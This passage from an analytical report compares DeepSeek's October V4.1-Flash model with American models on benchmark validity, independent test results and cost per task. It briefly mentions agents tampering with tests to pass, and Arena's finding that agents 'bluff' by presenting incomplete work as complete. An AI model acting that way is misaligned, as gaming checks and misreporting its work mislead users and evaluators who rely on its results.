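Leakage, or contamination, is more serious. If a benchmark's questions and answers get into the training data, the model can recall a solution instead of working one out. DeepSWE is better protected than most coding benchmarks, many of which reuse real changes to public software that a model may have read during training. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote its tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects. In June, Datacurve also searched those projects for code resembling its solutions and found none. The June revision closed other loopholes. Datacurve now deletes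 each project's later history from the agent's container, and it grades the finished code in a separate container so that an agent can't pass by tampering with the tests.

However, this protection weakens with time. Anyone can download Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, including its reference solutions. A company that trained a model in the autumn of 2026 could have included them in its training data by accident unless it deliberately filtered them out. This also applies to American companies that trained models after the dataset appeared. The official rules also deny agents internet access, which they could use to look for the solutions during the test. DeepSeek states in its model card that it cut off the network for Terminal-Bench 2.1 in its harness trials, but it makes no such statement for DeepSWE.

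V4-Flash's score on the benchmark rose from 7.3% for the April preview to 54.4% for the finished version, which differed only in its post-training, according to a table that DeepSeek published in July (reproduced by NVIDIA, 2026). Leaked solutions could produce a rise like this, but so could legitimate training. The April preview may have been bad at long agentic tasks, and DeepSeek then gave its models a lot of practice at them.

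Some cases fall between these explanations. Automatically generated practice tasks like DeepSeek's can closely resemble benchmark tasks without copying them. Training on such tasks teaches a real skill, but the benchmark score may overstate how well the model handles less familiar work. DeepSeek's model card describes no check for overlap between the generated tasks and the benchmarks.

Newer tests can help show whether a model was trained too closely for older ones, and Terminal-Bench's successive versions are a rough example. DeepSeek's older V4-Pro scored 87.9% on version 2.1, almost level with Opus 5, but only 12.4% on version 4.0, where Opus 5 scored 51.8%. Kimi K3's scores fell in almost the same way. Developers may have trained V4-Pro and Kimi K3 too closely for the older test, but the fall alone doesn't prove it, because version 4.0 is also much harder and an easy test can hide a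 large difference in ability. The October model's 42.3% on version 4.0 is some evidence that DeepSeek's recent progress isn't confined to old, familiar tests.

### The accusation of copying from American models

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories of "industrial-scale campaigns" to extract Claude's capabilities for their own models. An April Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) also says that OpenAI made similar allegations in a letter to US lawmakers. The laboratories allegedly used distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. For example, a developer might send Claude thousands of programming problems and train its own model to imitate the answers.

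That April report includes the accusation but none of the evidence for it and no reply from DeepSeek. China's embassy in Washington rejected the allegations as "unjustified suppression of Chinese companies by the U.S." Anthropic made its accusation seven months before DeepSeek released the first V4.1 model, so it can't have been about the October model specifically, though DeepSeek may have reused older training data.

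DeepSeek's model card lists "on-policy distillation" as the last stage of post-training. In this method, the model being trained generates its own answers and a teacher model guides it towards better ones. The card doesn't name the teacher for this stage, and companies often use their own models as teachers, so the listing isn't an admission that DeepSeek used another company's model.

Even if the distillation accusation is true, it doesn't by itself invalidate the scores. DeepSWE runs the finished code to check whether it works, regardless of how the model learned to write it. Distillation would change what a score means if the stronger model had been answering benchmark questions, because the solutions would then be in DeepSeek's training data. It could also make a benchmark score a poorer guide to other work, since a model that imitates another on common tasks may be weaker on unusual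 ones.

The accusation matters more for claims about DeepSeek as a company. If its model learned much of its skill from Claude, a score close to Claude's is weak evidence that DeepSeek could have reached that level alone, or that it could overtake the models it learned from.

### What outsiders can check

DeepSeek has made its claims unusually easy to test. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the exact model and run it at the published settings. For the September model, DeepSeek also gave step-by-step instructions for reproducing its DeepSWE results with both the official harness and its own. An outside company, Together AI, tested an earlier model by running 900 DeepSWE attempts with GPT-5.6 Luna and the July version of V4-Flash. DeepSeek's model scored 14 points lower, according to AInauten's *DeepSeek-V4 Flash 0731 vs GPT-5.6 Luna on DeepSWE*.

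Closed models are harder to check because the developer or a government can cut off access. In June, a US government directive suspended access to Claude Fable 5 during Datacurve's tests, leaving 73 of its 2,260 trials unfinished. American companies also don't always describe their methods as fully as DeepSeek does. According to LLM Reference, Anthropic's DeepSWE result for the later Claude Fable 5.2 came from a "standard configuration", and Anthropic did not name the harness.

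DeepSeek also publishes results that are unfavourable to its own model. In its July table, Claude Opus 4.8 beat DeepSeek's model on every row. In its September table, DeepSeek's model was behind both American models on more rows than it was ahead of both. The figures that undermine its lead on Terminal-Bench 2.1 come from DeepSeek's own model card. DeepSeek could have left all of these out. It had a strong incentive to choose favourable conditions for its headline scores, but it gave readers much of the information they need to correct for them.

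## What did independent testers find?

In independent tests, the October model performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, worse than Claude Opus 5, and far worse than the strongest American models then on sale. These results agree with DeepSeek's main table but not with its DeepSWE chart, which showed the October model ahead of GPT-6 Astra. The three organisations that tested the model most broadly all ran it at maximum reasoning effort, so a low setting can't explain the weaker results.

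### The Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)* gives the October model 45 on version 4.3.2 of the Intelligence Index, the company's combined score from ten tests. That was the second-highest score among 121 open-weight models with more than 150 billion parameters. Their median score was 19.

| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Work on business projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files |
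| GDPval-AA | Produce finished files for tasks from finance, law, healthcare and other professions |
| AutomationBench-AA | Complete office workflows in simulated versions of apps such as Gmail and Slack |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Carry out long tasks on the command line |
| SciCode | Write code for scientific problems |
| CritPt | Solve physics problems |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert-level academic questions |
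| GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents |
| AA-Omniscience | Recall facts, and decline to answer instead of guessing |
| AA-LCR | Reason about very long texts |

Artificial Analysis sorts the tests into four categories and takes a weighted average:

Index = 0.30 × agents + 0.30 × general + 0.20 × coding + 0.20 × scientific reasoning

Most of the tests produce a percentage, but AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA produce Elo ratings, like those of chess players, because AI judges compare two models' work on the same task. Artificial Analysis converts a rating to a score with the formula (Elo − 500)/2000. On GDPval-AA, it fixes the rating of DeepSeek's September model at 1600 as the reference point, so that model scores (1600 − 500)/2000 = 0.55, or 55 out of 100.

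Artificial Analysis grades AA-Briefcase with panels of three AI judges from different companies to reduce bias, but all the judges are American models, made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If AI judges prefer work that resembles their own, this still puts DeepSeek at a disadvantage.

Leaked questions are less of a concern here than with public benchmarks, because tests with private tasks or answers carry 45% of the weight.

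For American models, the closest comparison comes from September, when Artificial Analysis announced version 4.3.

| Model | Developer | Score | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 53 | 4.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 53 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 51 | 4.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 50 | 4.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 48 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 47 | 4.3 |
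| **October model** | DeepSeek | **45** | 4.3.2 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 44 | 4.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 44 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (August) | DeepSeek | 36 | 4.3 |

The October model scored 2 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, 6 below Opus 5 and 8 below the two leaders. Version 4.3.2 is a small revision of 4.3, but small revisions can change scores a little. When Artificial Analysis (2026) made a similar revision in August, scores rose slightly because the grading had improved. The 2-point gap to GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore too small to mean much, but the gaps to Opus 5 and the leaders are probably meaningful.

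Google's models are missing from this list, but an earlier ranking gives a rough idea of where they stood. On version 4.2 of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google's best model below those of Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot and Z.ai then scored 44 on version 4.3, so the October model was probably at least as good as anything Google had on the index in early September, before Gemini 4 Argon.

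### Why the version number matters

Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the July version of V4-Flash a score of 50. The October model scored 45, but on a much harder version of the index, so the lower score does not necessarily mean that the model is worse.

In September, Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond because the best models were scoring close to the maximum. It added two much harder tests, AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf. A model gets credit for a GDP.pdf task only if its answer meets every criterion experts wrote for that task, and the best score at the time was 33.2%. Artificial Analysis then replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the far harder Terminal-Bench 4.0 in version 4.3.

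Unchanged models scored much lower on version 4.3 of the index, which is harder than earlier versions. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on version 4.1.1 and 51 on version 4.3. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reported a score of 57 for Kimi K3 on the July version, and the model scored 44 on version 4.3. If DeepSeek's July Flash model also lost 12 or 13 points, it would have scored about 37 or 38 on version 4.3. By this rough estimate, the Flash line gained 7 or 8 points between July and October.

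Artificial Analysis changed the index again in October with version 5. It removed GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR, added a programming test and a scientific research test, and replaced several other tests with harder or revised versions. Each of the four new categories counts for 25% of the score. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on version 5 in November, but this doesn't show that it was 20 points ahead of the October model. Measuring that gap would require version 5 scores for both models.

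Such scores were scarce at first. The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka keeps a gallery of language models with their index scores. Artificial Analysis lists 87 of these models, but on 2 November the gallery had version 5 totals for only 15 of them (Raschka, 2026). He stores the older scores separately because a difference between versions may come from the tests as well as from the models.

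Two models with the same total score can be good at quite different things. In his gallery, Mistral Large 4, a French model, had a total of 26.0 on version 5, but its category scores ranged from 13.0 in science to 40.6 in knowledge work.

### Results from real users

Arena is a company that ranks AI models by how well they perform for users of its website. In its Agent Mode, users give a model their own tasks, such as writing code, researching a question or creating a document, and the model uses tools to carry them out. Users started 160,480 tasks in one week. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5%, and debugging made up 8.9%.

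The site assigns a model to each session at random. This matters because users with the hardest tasks might otherwise choose the strongest models, which would make those models look worse than they are. With random assignment, every model gets a similar mix of users and tasks. Arena can then estimate a model's effect with a subtraction:

net improvement = average result with this model − average result across all models

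The second average normally gives every model equal weight, however many sessions each one had. Recent sessions count for more than old ones. Arena does the calculation separately for each of several signals and then averages the answers. When it launched the ranking in June, it used five:

- whether the user marked the task as a success
- whether the user praised the work more often than they complained about it
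- whether the model fixed its mistakes when the user corrected it
- how quickly it recovered from a failed command
- whether it tried to use tools that don't exist

Suppose users mark 70% of tasks as successful with one model, while the average across all models is 60%. The model gets +10 on the first signal. If it is exactly average on the other four, its net improvement is +2.

The October model joined this ranking on 19 October, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). By then, Arena had revised two of the signals to give models credit for work that needed no correction and for avoiding failed commands. Both changes favour models that get things right the first time, which Arena said was a strength of the newest frontier models.

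Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks* gives the October model a net improvement of +5.13%. DoNews' *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash登顶Agent Arena开源模型榜首* (2026) reports the same figure, based on 7,498 sessions, and says the model ranked 11th overall and first among open-weight models. It says the model also ranked first among open-weight models on Arena's separate web-development ranking, where people compare two models' websites and pick the better one. DoNews discloses that an AI model wrote the article, which is the only source here for the ranks and the session count.

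In November, Arena changed its method again and began publishing separate indexes for different kinds of work. The table shows October's net improvement beside Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) of 22 November, which covers only programming sessions. Some of the models listed came out after the October model.

| Model | Net improvement, October | Coding Index, November |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | — | 1,487 |
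| Claude Opus 5.5 | +20.35% | 1,380 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | — | 1,327 (preliminary) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | — | 1,313 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +15.15% | 1,279 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +13.72% | 1,241 |
| **October model** | **+5.13%** | **1,127** |
| GPT-6 Luna | +2.86% | 1,122 |

The October model scored higher than the average model on the site, but it was much closer to GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's budget model, than to GPT-6 Astra. On programming alone, it nearly tied with Luna.

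The October model trailed the leading models by more than chance can explain, with GPT-6.1 Sol 8.6 points ahead and Astra 10 ahead. If all 7,498 sessions give an answer on a yes-or-no signal, the 95% margin of error is at most 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/7,498), or 1.1 percentage points. The margin is probably wider for some signals, because not every user clicks a button or makes a comment. The model's lead among open-weight models is much less certain, since Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro was only 1.4 points behind.

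Older Arena results are a poor comparison for the October model. In August, Arena (2026) reported a net improvement of +12.19% for Claude Opus 5 and +10.86% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Net improvement is measured relative to the average of the models on the site, so an unchanged model's score falls when strong models join. Several joined in September and October, so the October model may have been closer to Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol than these figures suggest.

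Arena's tasks are real and constantly changing, so developers cannot prepare a model for them in advance. But its results depend on users noticing mistakes. Arena found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete, which it calls "bluffing". If the user believes the agent, the task may count as a success.

### Professional work and cybersecurity

Surge AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data, also gave the October model three tests of professional work. In its *DAYJOB* benchmarks, an agent has to work out for itself what a job requires. The tax test, for example, has 50 assignments with 1,789 files in total. The agent has to study a client's records, spot issues the client may have missed, and produce reliable tax work. An attempt passes only if it meets 95% of the grading standard.

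All figures are percentages.

| Model | Finance | Healthcare | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.5 | 48.3 | 9.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 37.3 | 28.4 | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.5 | 31.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.5 | 25.2 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30.5 | 23.6 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.8 | 22.0 | — |
| **October model** | **12.5** | **6.0** | **1.2** |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.8 | 4.4 | — |
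| GLM-5.3 | 11.0 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.8 | 1.2 | — |
| Kimi K3 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.5 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

The October model was again about equal to GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored roughly half as high as Opus 5 in finance and about a quarter as high in healthcare. GPT-6 Astra scored three times as high as the October model in finance and nearly five times as high in healthcare.

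These gaps are much larger than the 8 points between the October model and Astra on the Intelligence Index, partly because of how Surge AI grades. If a task requires many things to go right, a model that is slightly less reliable at each of them will fail far more often. Suppose a task has 20 independent steps and one mistake spoils the result. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in 36% of attempts (0.95²⁰), while a model that is right 90% of the time succeeds in 12% (0.90²⁰). The gaps still matter to anyone who needs finished work, but they don't mean that Astra is three to five times as capable in general.

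In finance, the October model scored nearly three times as high as Google's cheaper model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and nearly twice as high as OpenAI's, GPT-6 Luna. So DeepSeek's own tests aren't the only evidence that it does well among budget models, although Arena's users found little difference between it and Luna at programming.

Vals AI reported that the October model beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on one cybersecurity task. However, DeepSeek's model was far less efficient, and a win on one task doesn't show that it is better at security work in general.

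### The US government's test of an earlier model

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluates AI models for the US government. In early December, NIST's list of CAISI publications included evaluations of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 but none of a V4.1 model. The V4-Pro evaluation covers the April preview, so its scores don't apply to the October model, but it still helps check how DeepSeek presents its results.

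According to CAISI (2026), DeepSeek's own figures suggested that the V4-Pro preview was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In CAISI's tests, it performed close to GPT-5, an older model. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

| Benchmark | Ability | V4-Pro preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
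| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity challenges | 32% (partly estimated) | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek's model kept up with US frontier models on well-known public science and mathematics tests, but fell far behind on PortBench, a private test that CAISI built.

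To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from exam research. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and estimates an ability for every model and a difficulty for every task:

probability of success = 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI rescales the abilities so that a 200-point lead triples the odds of success. The V4-Pro preview scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that the V4-Pro preview solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

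CAISI also repeated DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond test and got the same result. The preview looked stronger in DeepSeek's report mainly because of the benchmarks DeepSeek chose.

### Do the outside scores match DeepSeek's?

The Intelligence Index includes three of the four benchmarks on which DeepSeek compared the October model with Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but Artificial Analysis runs two of them differently. It runs Terminal-Bench 4.0 with mini-SWE-agent instead of DeepSeek's harness. AutomationBench-AA has a private set of 657 tasks and gives partial credit for unfinished work, but a model scores zero on any task where it breaks a business rule. The two companies' scores on these tests would probably differ even if both measured accurately.

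The most direct checks are of DeepSeek's earlier models. Besides CAISI's GPQA Diamond result, the only apparent match with DeepSeek's own figures is the July model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* presents that score as an independent finding, but separate tests with different harnesses would seldom agree to a tenth of a point, so the article may have repeated DeepSeek's number.

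The clearest mismatch is the 16-point gap between DeepSeek's and Vals AI's scores for the September model on the same benchmark. Honest testers often differ by much less. On GDP.pdf, for example, GPT-6 Astra scored 33.2% when Artificial Analysis tested it and 34.2% when Surge AI did. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28.2% and 30.7%, respectively.

The harness doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, because even DeepSeek's result with Codex was nearly 10 points above Vals AI's. Vals AI's lower effort setting probably explains some of the rest, though a much larger change in effort changed the model's DeepSWE score by only about half this gap. DeepSeek's headline score therefore looks like a best case that users are unlikely to reproduce in other conditions.

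Independent tests support DeepSeek's rankings more than its Terminal-Bench score. In both DeepSeek's tables and the outside tests, the October model is about level with GPT-5.6 Sol and weaker than Opus 5. In the outside tests, it scored slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index and slightly above it in finance and healthcare, and it trailed Opus 5 on all three.

The DeepSWE chart is much harder to reconcile with the outside tests. It showed the October model ahead of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, but both GPT models comfortably beat the October model in Arena's programming sessions and in all three of Surge AI's tests. DeepSeek's DeepSWE scores could still be accurate, because DeepSWE tasks require a specific change to existing code, while Arena's users also start new projects, change their minds and judge the results themselves.

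There is a similar contrast in office work. The October model's largest lead over Opus 5 in DeepSeek's table was on AutomationBench, where tasks have definite objectives and a program checks whether the model met them. Opus 5 was far ahead in Surge AI's finance and healthcare tests, where the agent has to work out what needs doing. The October model may be very good at following a well-defined procedure but much weaker at deciding what the procedure should be.

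## How much cheaper was it to use?

DeepSeek charged far less for the October model than American companies charged for their flagships. If both models used the same number of tokens, an agentic task could cost 54 times as much with GPT-6 Astra. But the October model uses more tokens than Astra, and Astra's measured cost was closer to 13 times as high. The October model had little or no price advantage over the cheapest American models.

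### Prices per token

DeepSeek bills separately for three kinds of token. New input is text the model has not processed before. Cached input is text it has already processed and can reread with little computation. Output is everything the model writes, including its reasoning.

At peak hours, a million tokens cost $0.30 as new input, $0.006 as cached input and $1.20 as output. At all other times DeepSeek charged half as much. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* defines the peak as 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC, Monday to Friday, which is 9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m. in Beijing, during the Chinese working day. The peak covers 35 of the 168 hours in a week, and none of them fall within office hours in New York, so developers working those hours would pay the lower price.

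The table compares these prices with American list prices, all per million tokens. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5 come from Franzen's September comparison, and those for Astra from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). The rest come from TMTPost's *硅谷AI杀疯了，DeepSeek们的性价比还剩多少？*, published the day before the October release.

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output |
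|---|---|---|---|
| **October model, off-peak** | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 |
| **October model, peak** | $0.30 | $0.006 | $1.20 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, up to 100,000 tokens | $0.10 | — | $0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | — | $1.20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 | — | $3.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | — | $10.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4.00 | $0.40 | $20.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 |

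Opus 5 cost 17 times as much as the October model at peak hours for new input, 21 times as much for output and 83 times as much for cached input. The gap is widest for cached input because DeepSeek discounts it by 98%, while most of the industry, according to Artificial Analysis, discounts it by 90%. The overall price gap therefore depends on how much of the work is rereading cached input.

### What an agentic task would cost

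At every step of an agent's task, the harness sends the model the whole history again. Suppose a task takes 27 steps and the history grows steadily to 150,000 tokens. The model rereads an average of 75,000 tokens per step, or about 2 million over the whole task, even though only 100,000 tokens of input are new and the model writes 50,000.

With the October model at peak hours, the bill is:

2 × $0.006 + 0.1 × $0.30 + 0.05 × $1.20 = $0.012 + $0.030 + $0.060 = $0.102

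Off-peak, it is $0.051. With Claude Opus 5, the same tokens cost:

2 × $0.50 + 0.1 × $5 + 0.05 × $25 = $1.00 + $0.50 + $1.25 = $2.75

Opus 5 is 27 times as expensive to use as DeepSeek's October model at peak hours and 54 times as expensive off-peak. Rereading makes up 36% of the Opus 5 bill and 12% of the DeepSeek bill.

The next table gives the bill for other models, assuming the usual 90% discount for those without a cached price in the table above.

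| Model | Bill for the example task | Multiple of the October model's peak bill |
|---|---|---|
| **October model, off-peak** | $0.051 | 0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, at its short-text price | $0.055 | 0.5 |
| **October model, peak** | $0.102 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.12 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.41 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $1.10 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.20 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $2.75 | 27 |
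| GPT-6 Astra | $5.50 | 54 |

These bills leave out some smaller charges. OpenAI adds 25% to the input price when it stores new text in the cache, which would add up to $0.25 to Astra's bill. DeepSeek charges $0.75 per 1,000 web searches, so 20 searches would add $0.015.

DeepSeek's price advantage grows as an agent rereads more text. Franzen gives the example of an agent that rereads the same 500,000 tokens in each of 100 requests. The rereading alone would cost $0.15 with the September model off-peak, $20 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $25 with Opus 5. When a user sends a new document and asks for a summary, the model has nothing to reread, and Opus 5 costs about 17 to 21 times as much as the October model at peak hours.

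DeepSeek's low bill also depends on the cache working. If an agent's software changed the beginning of the history at every step, DeepSeek would have to process all the text again as new input. The example task would then cost $0.69 at peak hours, nearly seven times as much.

### Measured cost per task

The bills above are based on every model using the same number of tokens, which is rarely true. A model that reasons at length or tries approaches that fail can cost more than its price per token suggests. Cost per task, the total bill for one benchmark task, accounts for this.

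Artificial Analysis found that the October model cost an average of $0.26 per task on its Intelligence Index. The September model had cost $0.40 at the same prices per token, so the update cut the cost per task by about a third. DeepSeek had promised shorter outputs, and the lower cost supports that claim.

Artificial Analysis called the October model "very verbose". The model wrote 210 million tokens to complete the index, 50% more than the median of 140 million for comparable large open-weight models. It ranked 21st of 43 in that group on cost. DeepSeek's price advantage is therefore mainly over American flagships, and is much smaller compared with other open-weight models.

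GPT-6 Astra is the best American comparison. Artificial Analysis put its cost at $0.82 per task at low effort, when it scored 53 on the index. Its cost varied up to fourfold between effort settings, so the most expensive setting cost about $3.30 per task. Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1's score at roughly 40% of the cost, which implies that Fable 5.1 cost about $8 per task.

| Model | Cost per task | Multiple of the October model's cost |
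|---|---|---|
| **October model, maximum effort** | $0.26 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | $0.82 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, most expensive setting | about $3.30 | about 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | about $8 | about 32 |

Astra was 54 times as expensive as the October model in the worked example but only about 13 times as expensive on the index, mostly because it used fewer output tokens. Astra used about 60 million, which cost $3,000 at its list price, while the October model used 210 million, which cost $252. Astra's output therefore cost about 12 times as much. Artificial Analysis also reported that Astra used fewer tokens than any other agent in a separate index of coding agents.

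The October model's $0.26 appears to be based on peak prices, since Artificial Analysis lists those. Running the same tasks off-peak would cost about $0.13. The October model's extra tokens don't necessarily make it slower than Astra, because it wrote 230 tokens per second and Astra wrote 54.

A later Artificial Analysis page lists Astra at maximum effort as costing $6.24 per task and scoring 57. Those figures seem to come from a newer version of the index, so comparing $6.24 with $0.26 would exaggerate DeepSeek's advantage.

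A second tester, Vals AI, ran DeepSeek's September model on its own benchmarks for $0.30 per test, the lowest cost among the 15 highest-scoring models. Kimi K3 scored nearly the same but cost $6.47 per test.

DeepSeek's DeepSWE chart helps identify the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both score and cost. DeepSeek published the chart as an image without a table of the costs, and didn't specify in the caption whether they reflect peak or off-peak prices. The difference could change the October model's cost by a factor of two, but it would hardly affect the comparison with Astra. The chart's claim about cost is easier to believe than its claim about ability, because every kind of token costs at least 33 times as much with Astra. The October model would have to use more than 33 times as many tokens to lose its cost advantage.

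### When is the more expensive model the better buy?

A failed task can cost much more than the tokens. Someone may have to find the mistake and redo the work, or a customer may suffer from it. The expected cost of using a model is therefore:

expected cost = price per task + probability of failure × cost of a failure

Suppose a hypothetical expensive model costs $2.00 per task and succeeds 85% of the time, while a cheap one costs $0.20 and succeeds 77% of the time. If a failure costs *F* dollars, the expected cost per task is 2.00 + 0.15*F* for the expensive model and 0.20 + 0.23*F* for the cheap one. These are equal when 0.08*F* = 1.80, or *F* = $22.50, so the expensive model is the better buy only if a failure costs more than that.

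For a programmer whose time costs $90 an hour, the two models have the same expected cost if a failure takes 15 minutes, or $22.50, to fix. The cheap model has the lower expected cost if a fix takes five minutes ($1.93 against $3.13), and the expensive model does if it takes an hour ($15.50 against $20.90).

The threshold also depends on how much more often the expensive model succeeds. It would fall to about $8 at the same invented prices with the pass rates from Surge AI's healthcare test (28.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 6.0% for the October model). There is no reason to pay more for work that both models do equally well.

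The cheap model is more attractive when automatic tests reliably catch every failure, because the user can run it again. Two attempts with the hypothetical cheap model cost at most $0.40, and at least one would succeed 95% of the time if the attempts were independent. In practice, a model that misinterprets a task once is likely to do so again, so the success rate would be lower. Without a reliable check, a person has to review every result, and their time can easily cost more than the cheap model saves.

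### American price cuts and subscriptions

American companies cut their prices substantially in the months before the October release. In late July, OpenAI reduced the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, three weeks after launching it. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* described a "full-scale price war" in which Anthropic was the clearest holdout. In August, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol by more than 20% and promised to keep the lower price until at least 21 November.

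By mid-October, Anthropic had also cut prices. According to TMTPost, Claude Haiku 5.5 cost up to 90% less than the previous Haiku. For requests of up to 100,000 tokens, it cost less per token than the October model off-peak, at least for new input and output. Beyond 100,000 tokens, the cut was only 50%, which implies about $0.50 for input and $2.50 for output. The example task ends with a history of 150,000 tokens, so its later steps would cost more than the table indicates. Haiku is also a small model for quick, frequent requests, so its low price is useful only for work it can do.

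Anthropic also takes 50% off batch jobs, which are requests that can wait. For such work, the relevant comparison is between DeepSeek's off-peak prices and Anthropic's batch prices, which for Sonnet 5.5 are $1 for input and $5 for output. Batches are a poor fit for agents, which need the answer to one request before they can send the next, but DeepSeek's off-peak discount applies to agents too.

Subscriptions, which offer a monthly allowance for a fixed fee, changed the comparison much more than the price cuts did. TMTPost reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis tested how much these allowances were worth. SemiAnalysis measured how quickly each kind of token used up the allowance, then calculated what the same use would have cost at list prices. It based the calculation on its own agents' mix of tokens in September, which was about 96.6% cached input. Anthropic's $200-a-month plan covered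 up to $11,726 worth of Claude Opus 5.5, or 58.6 times the fee.

This would erase DeepSeek's price advantage for the heaviest users. If Opus 5.5 has the same list price as Opus 5, the $2.75 example task would cost a subscriber who used the whole allowance about $0.047, slightly less than the October model's off-peak bill. But the plan would become cheaper than DeepSeek only at about 3,900 such tasks a month at off-peak prices, or nearly 2,000 at peak prices. Even the lower figure is about 65 tasks a day, so most individuals would still pay less with DeepSeek.

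Anthropic gave away usage as well. Subscribers received monthly credits of $100 to $500 depending on their plan, and start-ups could get a free year of its team plan with $1,000 in credits. Such offers can make Claude cheaper than DeepSeek for a small company until the credits run out. They help much less if a business builds a model into its own product and serves many customers, because it must pay list prices for most of its use.

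TMTPost also quotes developers who found Chinese models expensive for real work. One used 30% of a monthly Kimi allowance on a coding task that took about six hours. These complaints are weak evidence about the October model because they were about Kimi and GLM subscriptions, and SemiAnalysis did not test a DeepSeek plan.

### DeepSeek's own price rises

DeepSeek raised its prices while American prices fell. V4-Flash originally cost $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. In August, DeepSeek introduced peak pricing, which raised the output price to $1.32 at peak hours and $0.66 at other times (Fortune, 2026), so even the off-peak price was more than double the original. DeepSeek partly reversed the increase with its September model and left prices unchanged in October.

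| Date in 2026 | Model | New input, peak / off-peak | Output, peak / off-peak | Example task, peak / off-peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until 16 August | V4-Flash | $0.14 at all hours | $0.28 at all hours | $0.034 at all hours |
| From 16 August | V4-Flash | $0.44 / $0.22 | $1.32 / $0.66 | $0.138 / $0.069 |
| From 10 September | V4.1-Flash | $0.30 / $0.15 | $1.20 / $0.60 | $0.102 / $0.051 |

The best-known claim about DeepSeek's prices predates the August rise. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026) reported that the July version of V4-Flash was "more than 100 times cheaper" to run than Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis had measured V4-Flash's cost at $0.03 per test, compared with $1.86 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $3.15 for Fable 5. The ratio of 105 was correct for V4-Flash in July, but it doesn't apply to the October model. At peak hours, the example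 task cost three times as much with the October model as with V4-Flash in July.

The July model's $0.03 and the October model's $0.26 come from different versions of the index, so the ninefold increase between them does not measure how much DeepSeek's prices rose.

### Other hosts and running the model yourself

Because the October model has open weights, other companies also sell access to it. The day after the release, ModelIndex.ai's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 11 offers from nine companies. Four companies charged DeepSeek's peak price for new input and output, and others charged less than its off-peak price.

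| Host | New input | Cached input | Output | Example task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
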